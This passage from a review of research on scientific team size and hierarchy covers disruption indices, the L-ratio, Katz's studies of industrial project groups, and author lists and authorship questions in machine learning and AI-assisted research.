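They also proposed an alternative that calculates a disruption score for each reference separately and averages them. In the invented example, the famous reference gives (6 − 2)/9 = 0.44 and the obscure one gives (8 − 0)/9 = 0.89, for an average of 0.67. On real papers, the average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better at identifying recognised breakthroughs. A randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time on the new index, compared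 with 73% on the standard one.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, object that the new index makes almost every important paper look disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms soon after another team had produced one in rubidium. The paper extended the earlier discovery, and it scores −0.55 on the standard index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 had positive scores on the new one.

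The reason is mathematical. If *N* later papers cite the new paper, *a* of them also cite a given reference, and *b* others cite only that reference, then

score for that reference = (*N* − 2*a*) / (*N* + *b*)

This score is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the new paper also cite the reference, so a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the new paper can never produce a negative score. The length of the reference list affects the two indices in opposite directions. If the invented paper had five more obscure references, each cited by one unrelated later paper, the new index would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 and the standard one would fall from 0.40 to 0.27.

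A heavily cited paper will score well on the new index almost automatically, because few of its references will have as many citations. This could explain much of the index's success with prizewinning papers, and perhaps also why large teams, whose papers attract more citations, score higher.

Lin and colleagues addressed the original question more simply by comparing papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the most developmental 5%. This comparison is cleaner than deleting references, but it covers only the developmental extreme, and large teams could also be overrepresented among the most disruptive papers. It may also understate a real effect, because a team with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite.

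The direction of the average effect is still uncertain, and the estimates on the standard index are small either way. (Wu is an author of the original study, both replies and the study of flat teams below, so these are not four independent findings.)

### Measuring hierarchy with the L-ratio

Xu and colleagues asked whether the way a team shares its leading roles matters more than its size. They analyzed 89,575 contribution statements, of which 60,681 came from PLOS ONE, 18,354 from PNAS, 9,364 from Nature and 1,176 from Science. They linked activities that the same author often reported together, then used a standard network clustering method to sort the activities into one leading and two supporting roles.

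| Role | Activities |
|---|---|
| Leading | Conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret, write |
| Direct support | Help, assist, prepare, develop, collect, generate, purify, carry, do, perform, conduct, analyse |
| Indirect support | Participate, provide, contribute, comment, discuss, edit |

The L-ratio is the share of a paper's authors who count as leaders, so a paper with two leaders among six authors has a ratio of 0.33. Xu and colleagues call a team tall when the ratio is below 0.5, and flatter teams have higher ratios. Some of the labels are debatable, because a statistician who did the entire analysis counts as support, while someone who wrote one section of the paper counts as a leader.

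To cover papers without contribution statements, Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict who led. Its inputs included each author's career length, citations, range of topics and number of earlier papers. Of the authors it labelled as leaders, 79% had reported a leading role, and it identified 79% of all authors who had reported one. Its predicted L-ratios correlated with the real ones at 0.66, so they captured about 44% of the variation. They then applied the model to 16,397,750 papers with at least two authors, published between 1950 and 2015.

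| Outcome | In flatter teams |
|---|---|
| Chance of being among the 10% most novel papers | Higher |
| Development (the disruption index with its sign reversed) | Lower |
| Citations in the first ten years | Fewer |
| Citations after twenty years | More |
| Papers that the leaders published that year | Fewer |
| Papers that the supporting authors published that year | More |

The novelty finding is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the disruption index. Xu and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it combined topics that rarely appear together. Their results for development again used percentiles, which can make small differences look large. The controls they list in *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (2022) include team size, career ages and funding, but not the length of the reference list. If tall teams cite more references, that alone would make them look more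 developmental.

The same paper reports that the L-ratio increased the explained variation by 167% for development and by 17% for novelty. These figures are hard to interpret because a large percentage increase can be trivial if the other variables explained almost nothing.

The model identifies leaders partly by how much they have already published, so it will tend to classify a paper by one prolific professor and five students as tall. The professor will publish more than the students whether or not the hierarchy helps. The productivity result therefore doesn't show that a PI would publish more by taking over all the leading roles.

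### What author fixed effects settle

Xu and colleagues used author fixed effects and found that the same person, on a team of the same size, produces more disruptive work when the team is flatter. The advantage of flat teams therefore can't come only from attracting scientists who are always more original.

Comparing papers by the same scientist doesn't rule out differences between projects. A biologist might develop a speculative theory with two colleagues who share all the thinking, and later join a drug trial whose protocol leaves most authors little to decide. The theory paper would probably be more novel even if the same three people had worked hierarchically. Coauthors also change from one paper to the next, and the scientist may have been a student on the first paper and a PI on the second. Xu and colleagues accept that the cause remains unclear.

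The findings also depend on how leadership is defined. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues that counted as leaders only those authors who had conceived and designed the experiments, and found that flatter teams were less disruptive. Sharing the interpretation and writing may therefore have different effects from having more people choose the question, and Xu and colleagues' results alone don't show which roles a PI should share.

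### Whether tall teams are becoming more common

According to Xu and colleagues, the share of tall (hierarchical) teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. But Liu and colleagues, who used contribution statements from PLOS journals and PNAS, classed only 20.6% of papers from outside East Asia as tall, compared with 45.0% from China and 39.7% from South Korea. Between 2009 and 2016, the share fell in all 15 countries they studied.

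The two studies cover different papers and periods. Xu and colleagues based their percentages on predicted roles across all of science, whereas Liu and colleagues used actual statements from a few journals, mostly in biology and medicine. Science as a whole could have become more hierarchical over 65 years while authors in these journals began to share credit more generously. CRediT, introduced in 2015, may have increased the number of recorded leaders in the newest papers because more authors report writing under it, but it came too late to explain most of the fall.

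Differences between journals probably don't explain the whole gap, because both studies include PLOS ONE and PNAS and use the same seven leading activities. In the statements Xu and colleagues analyzed, the average L-ratio was 0.43 for PLOS ONE and 0.45 for PNAS. In Liu and colleagues' data, half of the papers from outside East Asia had a ratio above 0.75 and only a fifth had one below 0.5, so the average for those papers must be at least 0.52. The two groups' software probably parsed the statements differently.

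Earlier counts by Larivière and colleagues suggest that Liu and colleagues' reading is closer to the truth. About 46% of authors in PLOS journals reported designing the experiments, and about as many reported writing the paper. Anyone who did either should count as a leader. Since some authors presumably did only one, the share of leaders should be above 46%, so an average of 0.43 for PLOS ONE looks too low.

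Small differences in how many leaders the software identifies can considerably change the share of teams classed as tall. A six-author paper with two recorded leaders is tall, but if the software identifies a third, the ratio of leaders to authors rises to 0.5 and the paper no longer counts as tall.

The historical rise is also uncertain because the model uses team size to predict the L-ratio. Large teams are usually more hierarchical today, so the model will predict more hierarchy as teams grow, even if scientists in 1950 divided their work differently. Journals did not print contribution statements then, so nobody can check the early predictions against them. Liu and colleagues' percentages are a better guide to recent papers in the journals studied, but can't show what happened over the whole period.

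### Beginners, leading scientists and prestige

Kamal and Baten (2025, *Beginner's Charm*) found that among 29 million papers, those with a higher share of first-time authors tended to be more disruptive, in every field and at every team size. The correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners explains about 1% of the variation in disruption. Teams with a higher share of beginners also generally received fewer citations. They cited less popular work, which could by itself raise their disruption scores, since fewer later papers will cite the same references. Poor records could also contribute. If a database fails to recognise an author's earlier papers and also misses some references, an experienced scientist looks like a beginner with a disruptive paper.

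In *Synergy, not size*, Zheng and Hou (2025) studied "key authors", who rank in the top 10% of their field for citations, productivity or past disruption. Papers with a key author had a disruption score 561% higher than papers without one. The percentage is large only because the comparison papers averaged close to zero; the difference was about 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1. Highly cited authors, though, had a negative effect of about the same size. Zheng and Hou also used a five-year citation window, which can reverse the apparent effect of team size.

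Zheng and Hou argue that "synergy", the benefit people get from working together, explains most of the effect of team size. However, they infer synergy from how common each team size is in a field, assuming that scientists choose the sizes that work best. A team size could also be common because grants pay for it or because authors add honorary names.

Zhang, Bi and Zhou's study of prestige is more relevant to PIs and students. They subtracted the first author's h-index from the last author's. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Papers whose first and last authors had similar h-indices had the highest average disruption, about 0.013, and a median of about 10 citations. As the last author's lead grew, average disruption fell to about −0.002 and median citations rose to about 38.

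The results suggest that a prestigious senior author may draw a junior one towards established research, but the two authors' level of prestige seems to matter more than the gap between them. Average disruption was 0.0148 when both authors were in the lowest of five prestige tiers and −0.0031 when both were in the highest. Pairing a student with a less famous PI might therefore change the kind of paper they write, but the study can't separate the PI's influence from the projects that famous PIs choose.

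Sharing leadership with technical experts may also make a team's work more novel. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, studied 273,109 papers from 76 large facilities, such as the synchrotrons that produce intense X-rays. Visiting teams wrote more novel papers when they included the facility's own scientists as coauthors, especially as joint leaders. Newcomers' papers were more novel even when staff only had supporting roles, while experienced visitors' papers were more novel only when staff were joint leaders. The study identified leaders with an adapted version of Xu and colleagues' classifier, so it may share some of that classifier's errors. The association may also arise partly because staff are more willing to help lead projects that already look original.

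### When a flat team grows

A flat team becomes taller as it grows unless the new members also lead. In Xu and colleagues' data, the proportion of leaders was highest in teams of two, while the proportion of authors in direct support peaked in teams of 11 and in indirect support in teams of 25. Liu and colleagues found that the L-ratio fell with team size in every country. The table shows what could happen if a team of three leaders added three people.

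| Team | Leaders | L-ratio | Pairs of leaders who have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 3 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Six, newcomers only support | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Six, everyone leads | 6 | 1.00 | 15 |
| Two separate teams of three | 3 in each | 1.00 | 3 in each |

If the newcomers only support, decisions stay as simple as before, but the newcomers get no practice at leading, and one more supporting member would make the team tall. If everyone leads, five times as many pairs of people have to agree on the design and the conclusions. Splitting into two teams avoids both problems if the work divides into two sensible projects and someone has time to supervise both.

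Xu and colleagues suggest giving junior scientists leading roles, since this can make a team flatter without hiring or dismissing anyone. That is easy to try, but none of these studies tested it by changing people's roles. A junior scientist also needs real influence over the question or the interpretation. Adding the same person's name to the author list would raise the L-ratio just as much without giving them that influence.

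The L-ratio also gives little information about how a PI runs a whole laboratory. If a PI writes one paper with each of twelve students and they share the writing, every paper has an L-ratio of 1, even if the PI chose all twelve questions. Adding a thirteenth student on the same terms would leave the ratio unchanged, but each student would get less of the PI's time.

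## Field studies of project teams in industrial laboratories

An author list doesn't record who talked to whom during the work, and many industrial projects never lead to a paper. From the 1950s to the 1980s, American researchers studied such projects by going into laboratories, asking staff to log their conversations and asking managers to rate the results. They paid more attention to how long people had worked together than to group size. The findings are still relevant to group size, because members of a large group get less of their leader's time and depend more on other contacts.

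### Contacts and autonomy

In 1966 Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews published a study of 1,300 scientists and engineers in eleven laboratories. Some of the laboratories belonged to universities and government, according to *The “creative years” and the research environment* (Pelz, 1964). Panels of colleagues judged each person's contribution to knowledge and usefulness to the organisation. Pelz and Andrews also counted papers, patents and unpublished reports. Rensis Likert describes the study in a chapter of Rosenthal's *Public Science Policy and Administration* (1973).

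People who preferred to follow their own ideas tended to perform better. Of 36 correlations between this preference and performance, 25 were at least 0.10 and none were negative, but a correlation of 0.10 explains only 1% of the variation in performance.

Autonomy was an advantage in departments with moderate coordination, but in the most loosely run departments the most autonomous people performed poorly. Pelz thought they had cut themselves off from anyone who might challenge them. People also did well when their supervisor, their colleagues and higher managers all had some say in their goals, as long as they could influence those people in turn.

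*Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs* compared 32 scientists, each working alone on a project, and found that those with high autonomy solved no more of their technical problems than those with low autonomy. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Pelz and Andrews found that effective scientists talked a lot with their colleagues. The conversations may have helped, or colleagues may have sought out the people who were already doing well. Groups were most useful at an intermediate age, when members had begun to specialise but were still interested in new areas. The older groups that stayed lively had members who liked working together but argued about technical strategy.

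### Fifty project groups in one company

The most detailed study of group age is Katz's *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1982. It covers the 345 engineers and scientists at the research centre of a large American corporation, where the work included fibres, yarn and urethane. Each person belonged to only one of 61 project groups, which had three to 15 members. Katz had sufficiently complete data for 50 of the groups.

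On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers and scientists listed everyone they had talked to about work, and how often. They left out social conversations and written communication. The response rate was 93%, and 68% of the conversations within the centre were reported by both people. Katz then calculated how much the average member of each group talked to six sets of people: others in the group, others in its department, the rest of the centre, other divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, members of the profession outside the company, and suppliers.

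Seven department managers and two laboratory directors used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew. They could consider schedule, cost, innovation, adaptability and cooperation with the rest of the company. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project. Katz did not tell them what the study was for.

Katz measured a group's age by the average time its current members had spent in it, so an old project could have a young group. One electronics company had been developing a flat television tube for over 25 years, but the current members had been on the team for an average of only 2.3 years.

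Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, used the same data and divided the groups into five sets of ten. (This NIH has nothing to do with the National Institutes of Health.)

| Average time members had spent in the group | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 | 0.70 |
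| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

The evidence for the decline after five years is stronger than the evidence for the rise before it. The ten oldest groups scored about 0.8 points below the 30 in the middle, and none was above average. The youngest groups scored nearly 0.6 points below the middle ones, but their ratings varied so much that this gap could be due to chance. The five age bands explain about 20% of the variation in ratings, whereas five random sets of ten groups would explain about 8%.

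Katz and Allen also smoothed the ratings with a moving average and fitted a curve:

rating = 4.89 × tenure^0.27 × e^(−0.10 × tenure)

The term with the exponent 0.27 rises with tenure, and Katz and Allen attributed this rise to people learning to work together. The last term falls, perhaps because the group becomes isolated. The curve peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. The curve explains over 80% of the variation in the smoothed data, but this is not impressive because smoothing had already removed most of the scatter.

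Takahashi and Inamizu (2012), in *Mysteries of NIH Syndrome*, object that Katz and Allen smoothed data with no clear trend and chose the curve's intercept arbitrarily. Their criticism of the curve is fair. The same hump can be split into a rising part and a falling part in many ways, so the formula doesn't show that two separate processes were at work. The criticism doesn't apply to the averages in the table, because they come from the original ratings.

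Earlier studies had also found that performance rose and then fell as groups aged, but they put the peak at different ages. In 1956, Herbert Shepard put it at 16 months, and in a 1970 study of 49 groups at an oil company, C. G. Smith put it at three to four years. Katz places Pelz and Andrews's peak at just under four years, while Katz and Allen place it at four or five. These studies support the idea that a group's performance can decline with age, but they are a poor guide to when a manager should change a team.

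### The drop in conversation

Members of the oldest groups talked less to one another, to other divisions and to outside professionals than members of middle-aged groups did. Their contact with their own department, the rest of the centre and suppliers did not clearly differ.

Katz and Allen linked this to what engineers call the "not invented here" syndrome. A group that has worked together for years comes to believe that it knows everything worth knowing about its field, so it stops listening to outsiders. They expected the members of such a group to talk more among themselves, but were surprised to find that they talked less. They suggested that members had become so specialised that they had less in common to discuss. Some of this decline may be harmless, since people who know each other's work well don't need to explain as much.

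This study did not measure whether old groups rejected outside ideas. *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* tested for such resistance across companies and found that they resisted knowledge from competitors, but not from customers, suppliers or universities. If teams behave like companies in this respect, rivalry may matter more than whether an idea comes from outside.

Katz argued that reduced communication at least partly explains the low ratings, because tenure had no significant link with ratings after adjusting for communication. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Katz tested three kinds of project separately, with only 12 research groups, 21 development groups and 17 technical service groups. Adding tenure to the analysis still raised the explained variation in ratings from 22% to 34% in development and from 14% to 31% in technical service. These increases were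 not statistically significant, but with so few groups the test could hardly rule out a further effect of tenure.

The argument is also partly circular, because managers could give a group credit for cooperating with the rest of the company. A group that often talked to marketing may have been rated higher for that alone.

### Age, task and selection

Long-standing groups had older engineers, so age alone might explain the decline. Katz and Allen checked this among the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years.

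| | Correlation with rating | After adjusting for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the group | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| Average age of members | −0.28 | −0.08 |

Time in the group is therefore the better explanation, although −0.28 is a weak correlation in a sample of 30. The conversation logs also support this. Engineers who had recently joined an old group talked roughly as little as its veterans, and veterans in younger groups talked roughly as much as their newer colleagues, so whatever reduced conversation seems to have affected whole groups.

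Some evidence also counts against the possibility that old groups had lower ratings because their work was duller or more self-contained. Ratings fell with tenure in research, development and technical service alike, and members of old groups said that their work depended on others just as much and their technology was changing just as fast. These answers are only moderate evidence, because an isolated group may not notice how fast its field is changing. Katz also could not adjust for how close each project was to completion.

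The company may have left its weaker engineers in the old groups, and this selection effect is harder to rule out. Later promotions suggest that engineers in the old groups were no less able than those in the middle-aged ones, unless the company was rewarding long service. About the same proportion from each went into higher management over the next five years, and the company promoted 19% of engineers from the old groups to senior technical posts, compared with 12% from the middle-aged ones.

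But low performance could also cause long tenure. A company may reassign people when a project succeeds and keep a struggling group together. Katz compared different groups over one short period, so the data can't show whether any group got worse with age.

The two working papers disagree on whether a manager should stagger the arrival of new members. In April 1980 Katz and Allen reported that groups did best when their members' tenures varied moderately, with a standard deviation of about three years. By December Katz had concluded that this probably arose because groups with a longer average tenure also have a wider spread of tenures, and had found no clear pattern after adjusting for average tenure. Both papers recommend bringing new people into old groups, but neither tested this.

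Most university laboratories are unlikely to reach an average tenure of five years. Members of the MIT biology laboratories that Conti and Liu studied stayed for about three and a half years. If everyone stayed exactly that long and arrivals were steady, the average member at any moment would have been there for 1.75 years. Such a laboratory constantly loses experienced people, which Jaravel and colleagues' results on inventors suggest is harmful. The PI is the member most likely to go stale, because the PI stays while others leave.

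### Distance and gatekeepers

Thomas Allen, Katz's coauthor, spent years studying how engineers get information. One of his best-known findings is that they are much less likely to talk regularly if they sit far apart. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, report that the probability of regular communication falls with the square of the distance. Moving two desks from 5 to 10 metres apart would therefore cut it to a quarter, and moving them to 20 metres, to a sixteenth. Most of the fall occurs within the first 50 metres.

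Companies usually seat people together because they need to talk, so moving a desk would probably change how much people talk by less than the curve suggests. Allen and colleagues also stress that even close neighbours rarely talk about work unless they have a reason to.

Belonging to the same department gives people a reason to talk, but less so in a large department. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare treat the effect of sharing a department as a function of 1/*N*, where *N* is the department's size. This is roughly what we would expect if each person can keep up only a limited number of regular contacts. Someone with five regular contacts in their department talks to half of their colleagues if it has 11 people, but only a tenth if it has 51. Kenna and Berche's critical-mass model is based on the same limit on close contacts.

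The idea of the gatekeeper also comes from Allen's *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1984). A gatekeeper keeps up with developments outside the organisation and explains them to colleagues in terms of the problem at hand. In Katz's study, none of the five development groups with an average tenure of five years or more had a gatekeeper. This may be because nobody in those groups could do the job, or because a gatekeeper can't function once colleagues stop talking, but five groups are too few to tell.

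In a university laboratory, the PI often acts as the gatekeeper, because they go to the most conferences and know the most people. Explaining outside work to each member takes time, so this job also gets harder as a group grows. A postdoc can easily share it, though, unlike the job of raising money.

### Useful contacts for different kinds of work

Whether a team benefits from having every member talk to outsiders depends on the project. In the table, research means producing new knowledge or concepts, development means combining known ideas into a new product or process, and technical service means improving existing products.

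| Kind of project | Contacts associated with better performance | Main route for outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Professionals outside the company | Every member's own contacts |
| Development | Marketing, manufacturing and other divisions | Gatekeepers |
| Technical service | Colleagues in the group and the company | Managers, according to Katz |

When every member of a development group talked a lot to outside professionals, the group did no better, and in some studies it did worse. Katz attributes this to a difference between research and development problems. A research problem means much the same thing everywhere, so a university chemist can understand it and help. A development problem depends on one company's machines, customers and habits, so even an excellent suggestion from an outsider may need someone to adapt it.

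The evidence for technical service projects is less consistent. Katz thought direct outside contact was unnecessary for such projects, but Katz and Allen say earlier studies had linked it to better performance.

Much of this evidence also comes from one place. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, found systematic differences in how 61 projects exchanged information with other areas, but Katz apparently drew the 50 groups from these same 61. The table is therefore best read as a plausible account of one large laboratory. It gives some reason for a PI doing basic research to encourage students to build their own outside contacts instead of relaying all outside information to them.

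### Later work on new teams and remote collaboration

Researchers have since studied similar questions with publication records. In *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured how many of a paper's authors had not worked together before. Fresher teams were associated with more original papers, as measured by the disruption index, and the association was stronger in larger teams.

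This seems to conflict with the low ratings of Katz's youngest groups. But the managers also cared about schedules and costs, which probably suffer while people are learning to work together. And new coauthors may be experienced scientists who know one another's work well, whereas a new industrial group may have to learn the technology from scratch.

Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023). Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, whatever their field or size. Members who worked in the same place were more likely to share the conceptual work, while remote members tended to collaborate on technical tasks. Distance may make it harder to think together. But scientists may also look for remote partners when a project is already well defined and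 needs a particular skill, and such a project would be less disruptive even if the whole team worked in one place.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the use of AI in the kind of product development that Katz studied. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals spent a day developing product ideas. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI model. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among those who used AI.

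For development groups, AI may therefore replace some of the knowledge that used to come from talking to marketing. The participants used 2024 models, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. But a one-day exercise can't show whether a group that relies on AI for years would become as isolated as Katz's oldest groups.

### Managers' ratings and their limits

Ratings can cover work that paper counts miss. A group that fixes a fault in a production line, or shows early on that an idea won't work, may publish nothing and still be very useful. Managers can also consider that one project was much harder than another. Secrecy and patents limit what industrial researchers publish, so a rating is often the only measure that covers every project.

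Individual managers agree less closely than the published reliability of 0.81 suggests, because that figure is for the average of several ratings. With 4.7 raters per project, it implies a correlation of only about 0.48 between any two managers. Averaging removes much of the random disagreement, but not errors that the managers share. If everyone at the centre believed that an old group was past its best, all its ratings would be low, whatever it had achieved that year.

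Ratings have another drawback for research on group size. A researcher can divide the number of papers by the number of people who wrote them, but can't meaningfully divide a rating of 5 by 12 people. If a group of four and a group of 12 both get a 5, the smaller group may have achieved as much with a third of the staff, or the managers may have expected less of it. Katz's groups varied from three to 15 people, but researchers can't tell from the ratings how much one more member would have added.

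The results also come from few companies and an earlier period. Katz's engineers learned about outside work mainly by talking to people, and the logs excluded anything in writing. An engineer today who seldom talks to outsiders may still read their papers, follow their code and ask an AI model about both, so fewer conversations don't necessarily mean isolation. A repeat of the study would also have to record messages and AI use, and follow the same groups for at least five years.

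## Author lists in machine learning research

Katz had to collect conversation logs to find out how engineers in one company worked together. Some companies now publish the names of everyone who worked on their large AI models, sometimes thousands of people. These lists show how a very large project divides its work, but not how many people each research lead directs.

### Growth in author counts

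Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. The mean number of authors on an accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026). Over the same period, the conference grew from fewer than 100 papers a year to about 4,500.

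Other studies cover more than one conference. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) uses 496,577 papers, half from conferences and half from journals. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares five subfields, and *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) gives figures for computer science as a whole. The most recent data come from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), which covers AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal or conference accepts them.

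| Papers | Period | Mean authors at the start | Mean authors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conferences and journals | 1990 to 2021 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| The core AI subfield | 2000–04 to 2020–24 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| All computer science | 2000 to 2024 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| AI preprints | 2021 to 2025 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

If NeurIPS papers also started with about two authors, a tripling would bring them to about six by 2024, somewhat more than in AI generally. Single-author papers fell from 31% of AI papers in 1990 to 3% in 2021.

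All of these figures are means, which a few very long author lists can distort. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) combined several fields and found that the mean rose from four authors to about eight between 1991 and 2024, while the median rose only from three to five. The same problem probably affects Maganur and Kejriwal's comparison of universities and companies. Preprints from universities went from 3.8 authors on average to 4.7, while those from companies went from 4.6 to more than eight in 2024. Suppose that companies posted 3,000 preprints in a year, and that 2,990 of them had five authors and the other ten had 1,000. The mean would be 8.3, although the typical paper still had five. (Maganur and Kejriwal also used a language model to sort papers by affiliation. In an early test it got 87 of 100 right, before they added a second step to catch unclear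 cases.)

As Fanelli and Larivière found for scientists generally, longer author lists can make individual researchers look more productive than they are. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, used fractional counting to split the growth in computer science papers into two parts:

papers = number of authors × average fractional output per author

Between 2010–12 and 2023–25, growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in AI preprints. The share exceeds 100% because average output per author fell slightly. For papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, the share was 101.4%.

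Li and colleagues found that people who published in both 2021 and 2025 had increased their output on average, even with credit divided among coauthors, but that many newcomers with few papers kept the overall average flat. So the figures can't show whether working in a larger team makes a given researcher more or less productive.

### Reports on large models

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind most of today's language models, has eight authors. According to a footnote, they contributed equally and are listed in random order. Reports on the large models built with that design have far longer author lists. The counts below are approximate, partly because companies revise the lists between versions.

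| Model | Company | Year of the report | People named as authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | About 280 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | 2023 | About 1,350 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 2025 | About 3,300 |

These differences are weak evidence of how much work each model took, because companies have different rules about whom to include. Meta's report on Llama 3 lists anyone who worked on the model for at least a fifth of the project, and labels those who did so for at least two thirds "core contributors". DeepSeek's list includes data labellers and, in a separate group, business and compliance staff. A university laboratory would probably thank these people in the acknowledgements or not mention them.

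Building a large model takes so many people because it involves several different jobs, most of them closer to engineering than to writing a paper. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 is a good guide to these jobs because it gives many people's specific tasks.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Some of the entries in the GPT-4 list |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Finding, cleaning and filtering text and images | Dataset sourcing and processing |
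| Infrastructure | Keeping thousands of chips working together | Supercomputing; hardware correctness; uptime and stability |
| Training | Designing the model and running the training | Architecture; optimization; "training run babysitting" |
| Later training | Teaching the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | Reinforcement learning; refusals; model safety |
| Evaluation | Measuring what the model can do and where it fails | Coding evaluations; contamination investigations |
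| Safety testing | Having experts try to make it misbehave | Expert red teaming; privacy evaluations |
| Deployment | Running the model for the public | Inference infrastructure; monitoring for misuse |

A fault in any of these can spoil the others. For example, if the training data contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination, the evaluations will overstate what the model can do. The specialists therefore depend heavily on one another.

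### How many people each lead directs

The GPT-4 list names an overall lead for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and separate leads for areas including supercomputing, infrastructure, throughput, hardware correctness, and architecture and data. Some leads had deputies or shared the job, and some people appear in several parts of the list.

The first Gemini report sets out the hierarchy more formally. Leads were responsible for a sub-team throughout the project. Below them, core contributors had a significant impact throughout, and contributors were involved for part of the project. Above the leads, overall technical leads set the direction of the whole effort and program leads organised it. Research managers did similar organising work on a smaller scale.

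The length of an author list gives almost no information about the size of these sub-teams. Suppose one company has a head who directs eight people, each of whom directs eight more, each of whom directs another eight, for a total of 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 people. A second company has a head who directs 24 people, each of whom directs another 24, for a total of 1 + 24 + 576 = 601. Their author lists would be about equally long, but each lead in the second company supervises three times as many people. To tell the companies apart, a researcher would need to know who reported to whom. Even the GPT-4 list doesn't show this, because it groups people by task rather than by manager.

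Dividing a model report by its number of authors is also a poor measure of productivity. Each author of the Gemini 2.5 report would get about 0.0003 of a paper, so a student who wrote one minor paper alone would appear about 3,300 times as productive. The project's main product was a model, and the report only describes it. Google could also have published the same work as twenty papers, which would have multiplied everyone's output by twenty without any extra research. Someone who spent a fifth of their time on Llama 3 counts as much in the author total as someone who worked on nothing else.

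A research lead can learn more from the roles named in such a list than from its length. The roles show that companies divide the direction of hundreds of people among several leads, including leads for data or evaluation who may know more about those subjects than the overall lead does. But the list doesn't show whether this arrangement worked well.

### Companies and AI systems as authors

Long author lists give everyone some credit, but they make it hard to see who did what. Some companies avoid the problem by listing the company as the author. OpenAI did this in May 2026 with its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question in geometry about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a blogger then named the researchers who had prompted the AI and checked the proof. It reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected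 that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

Bubeck has a reasonable argument, because the people who built the model contributed at least as much to the proof as those who typed the question. But a company signature hides the work of junior staff, who may need evidence of it for their next job, and readers don't know whom to ask about a mistake. A contribution statement like GPT-4's would largely solve both problems while still crediting the whole company.

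Naming the AI as an author is more controversial. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends this argument to AI systems that carry out research independently. Pennock would require scientists to supervise these systems carefully, disclose what the systems did and answer for the results.

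*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that in February 2026 four theoretical physicists who had used ChatGPT extensively listed the OpenAI employee Kevin Weil as a coauthor "on behalf of" the model. This compromise gives readers a person to contact, but it also makes that person an author based on work the model did, which is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that authors must have contributed to a paper themselves.

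Mathematicians have argued most about whether an AI system can be an author, because AI now proves important theorems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, affirms "the humanity of authorship". Several mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be credited as its author. In reply, *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position as a political statement, not one meant to follow logically from some universal concept of an author. That seems right, because an AI system can qualify if authorship means having produced the proof but not if it means being accountable for it, and a community has to choose which meaning it wants.

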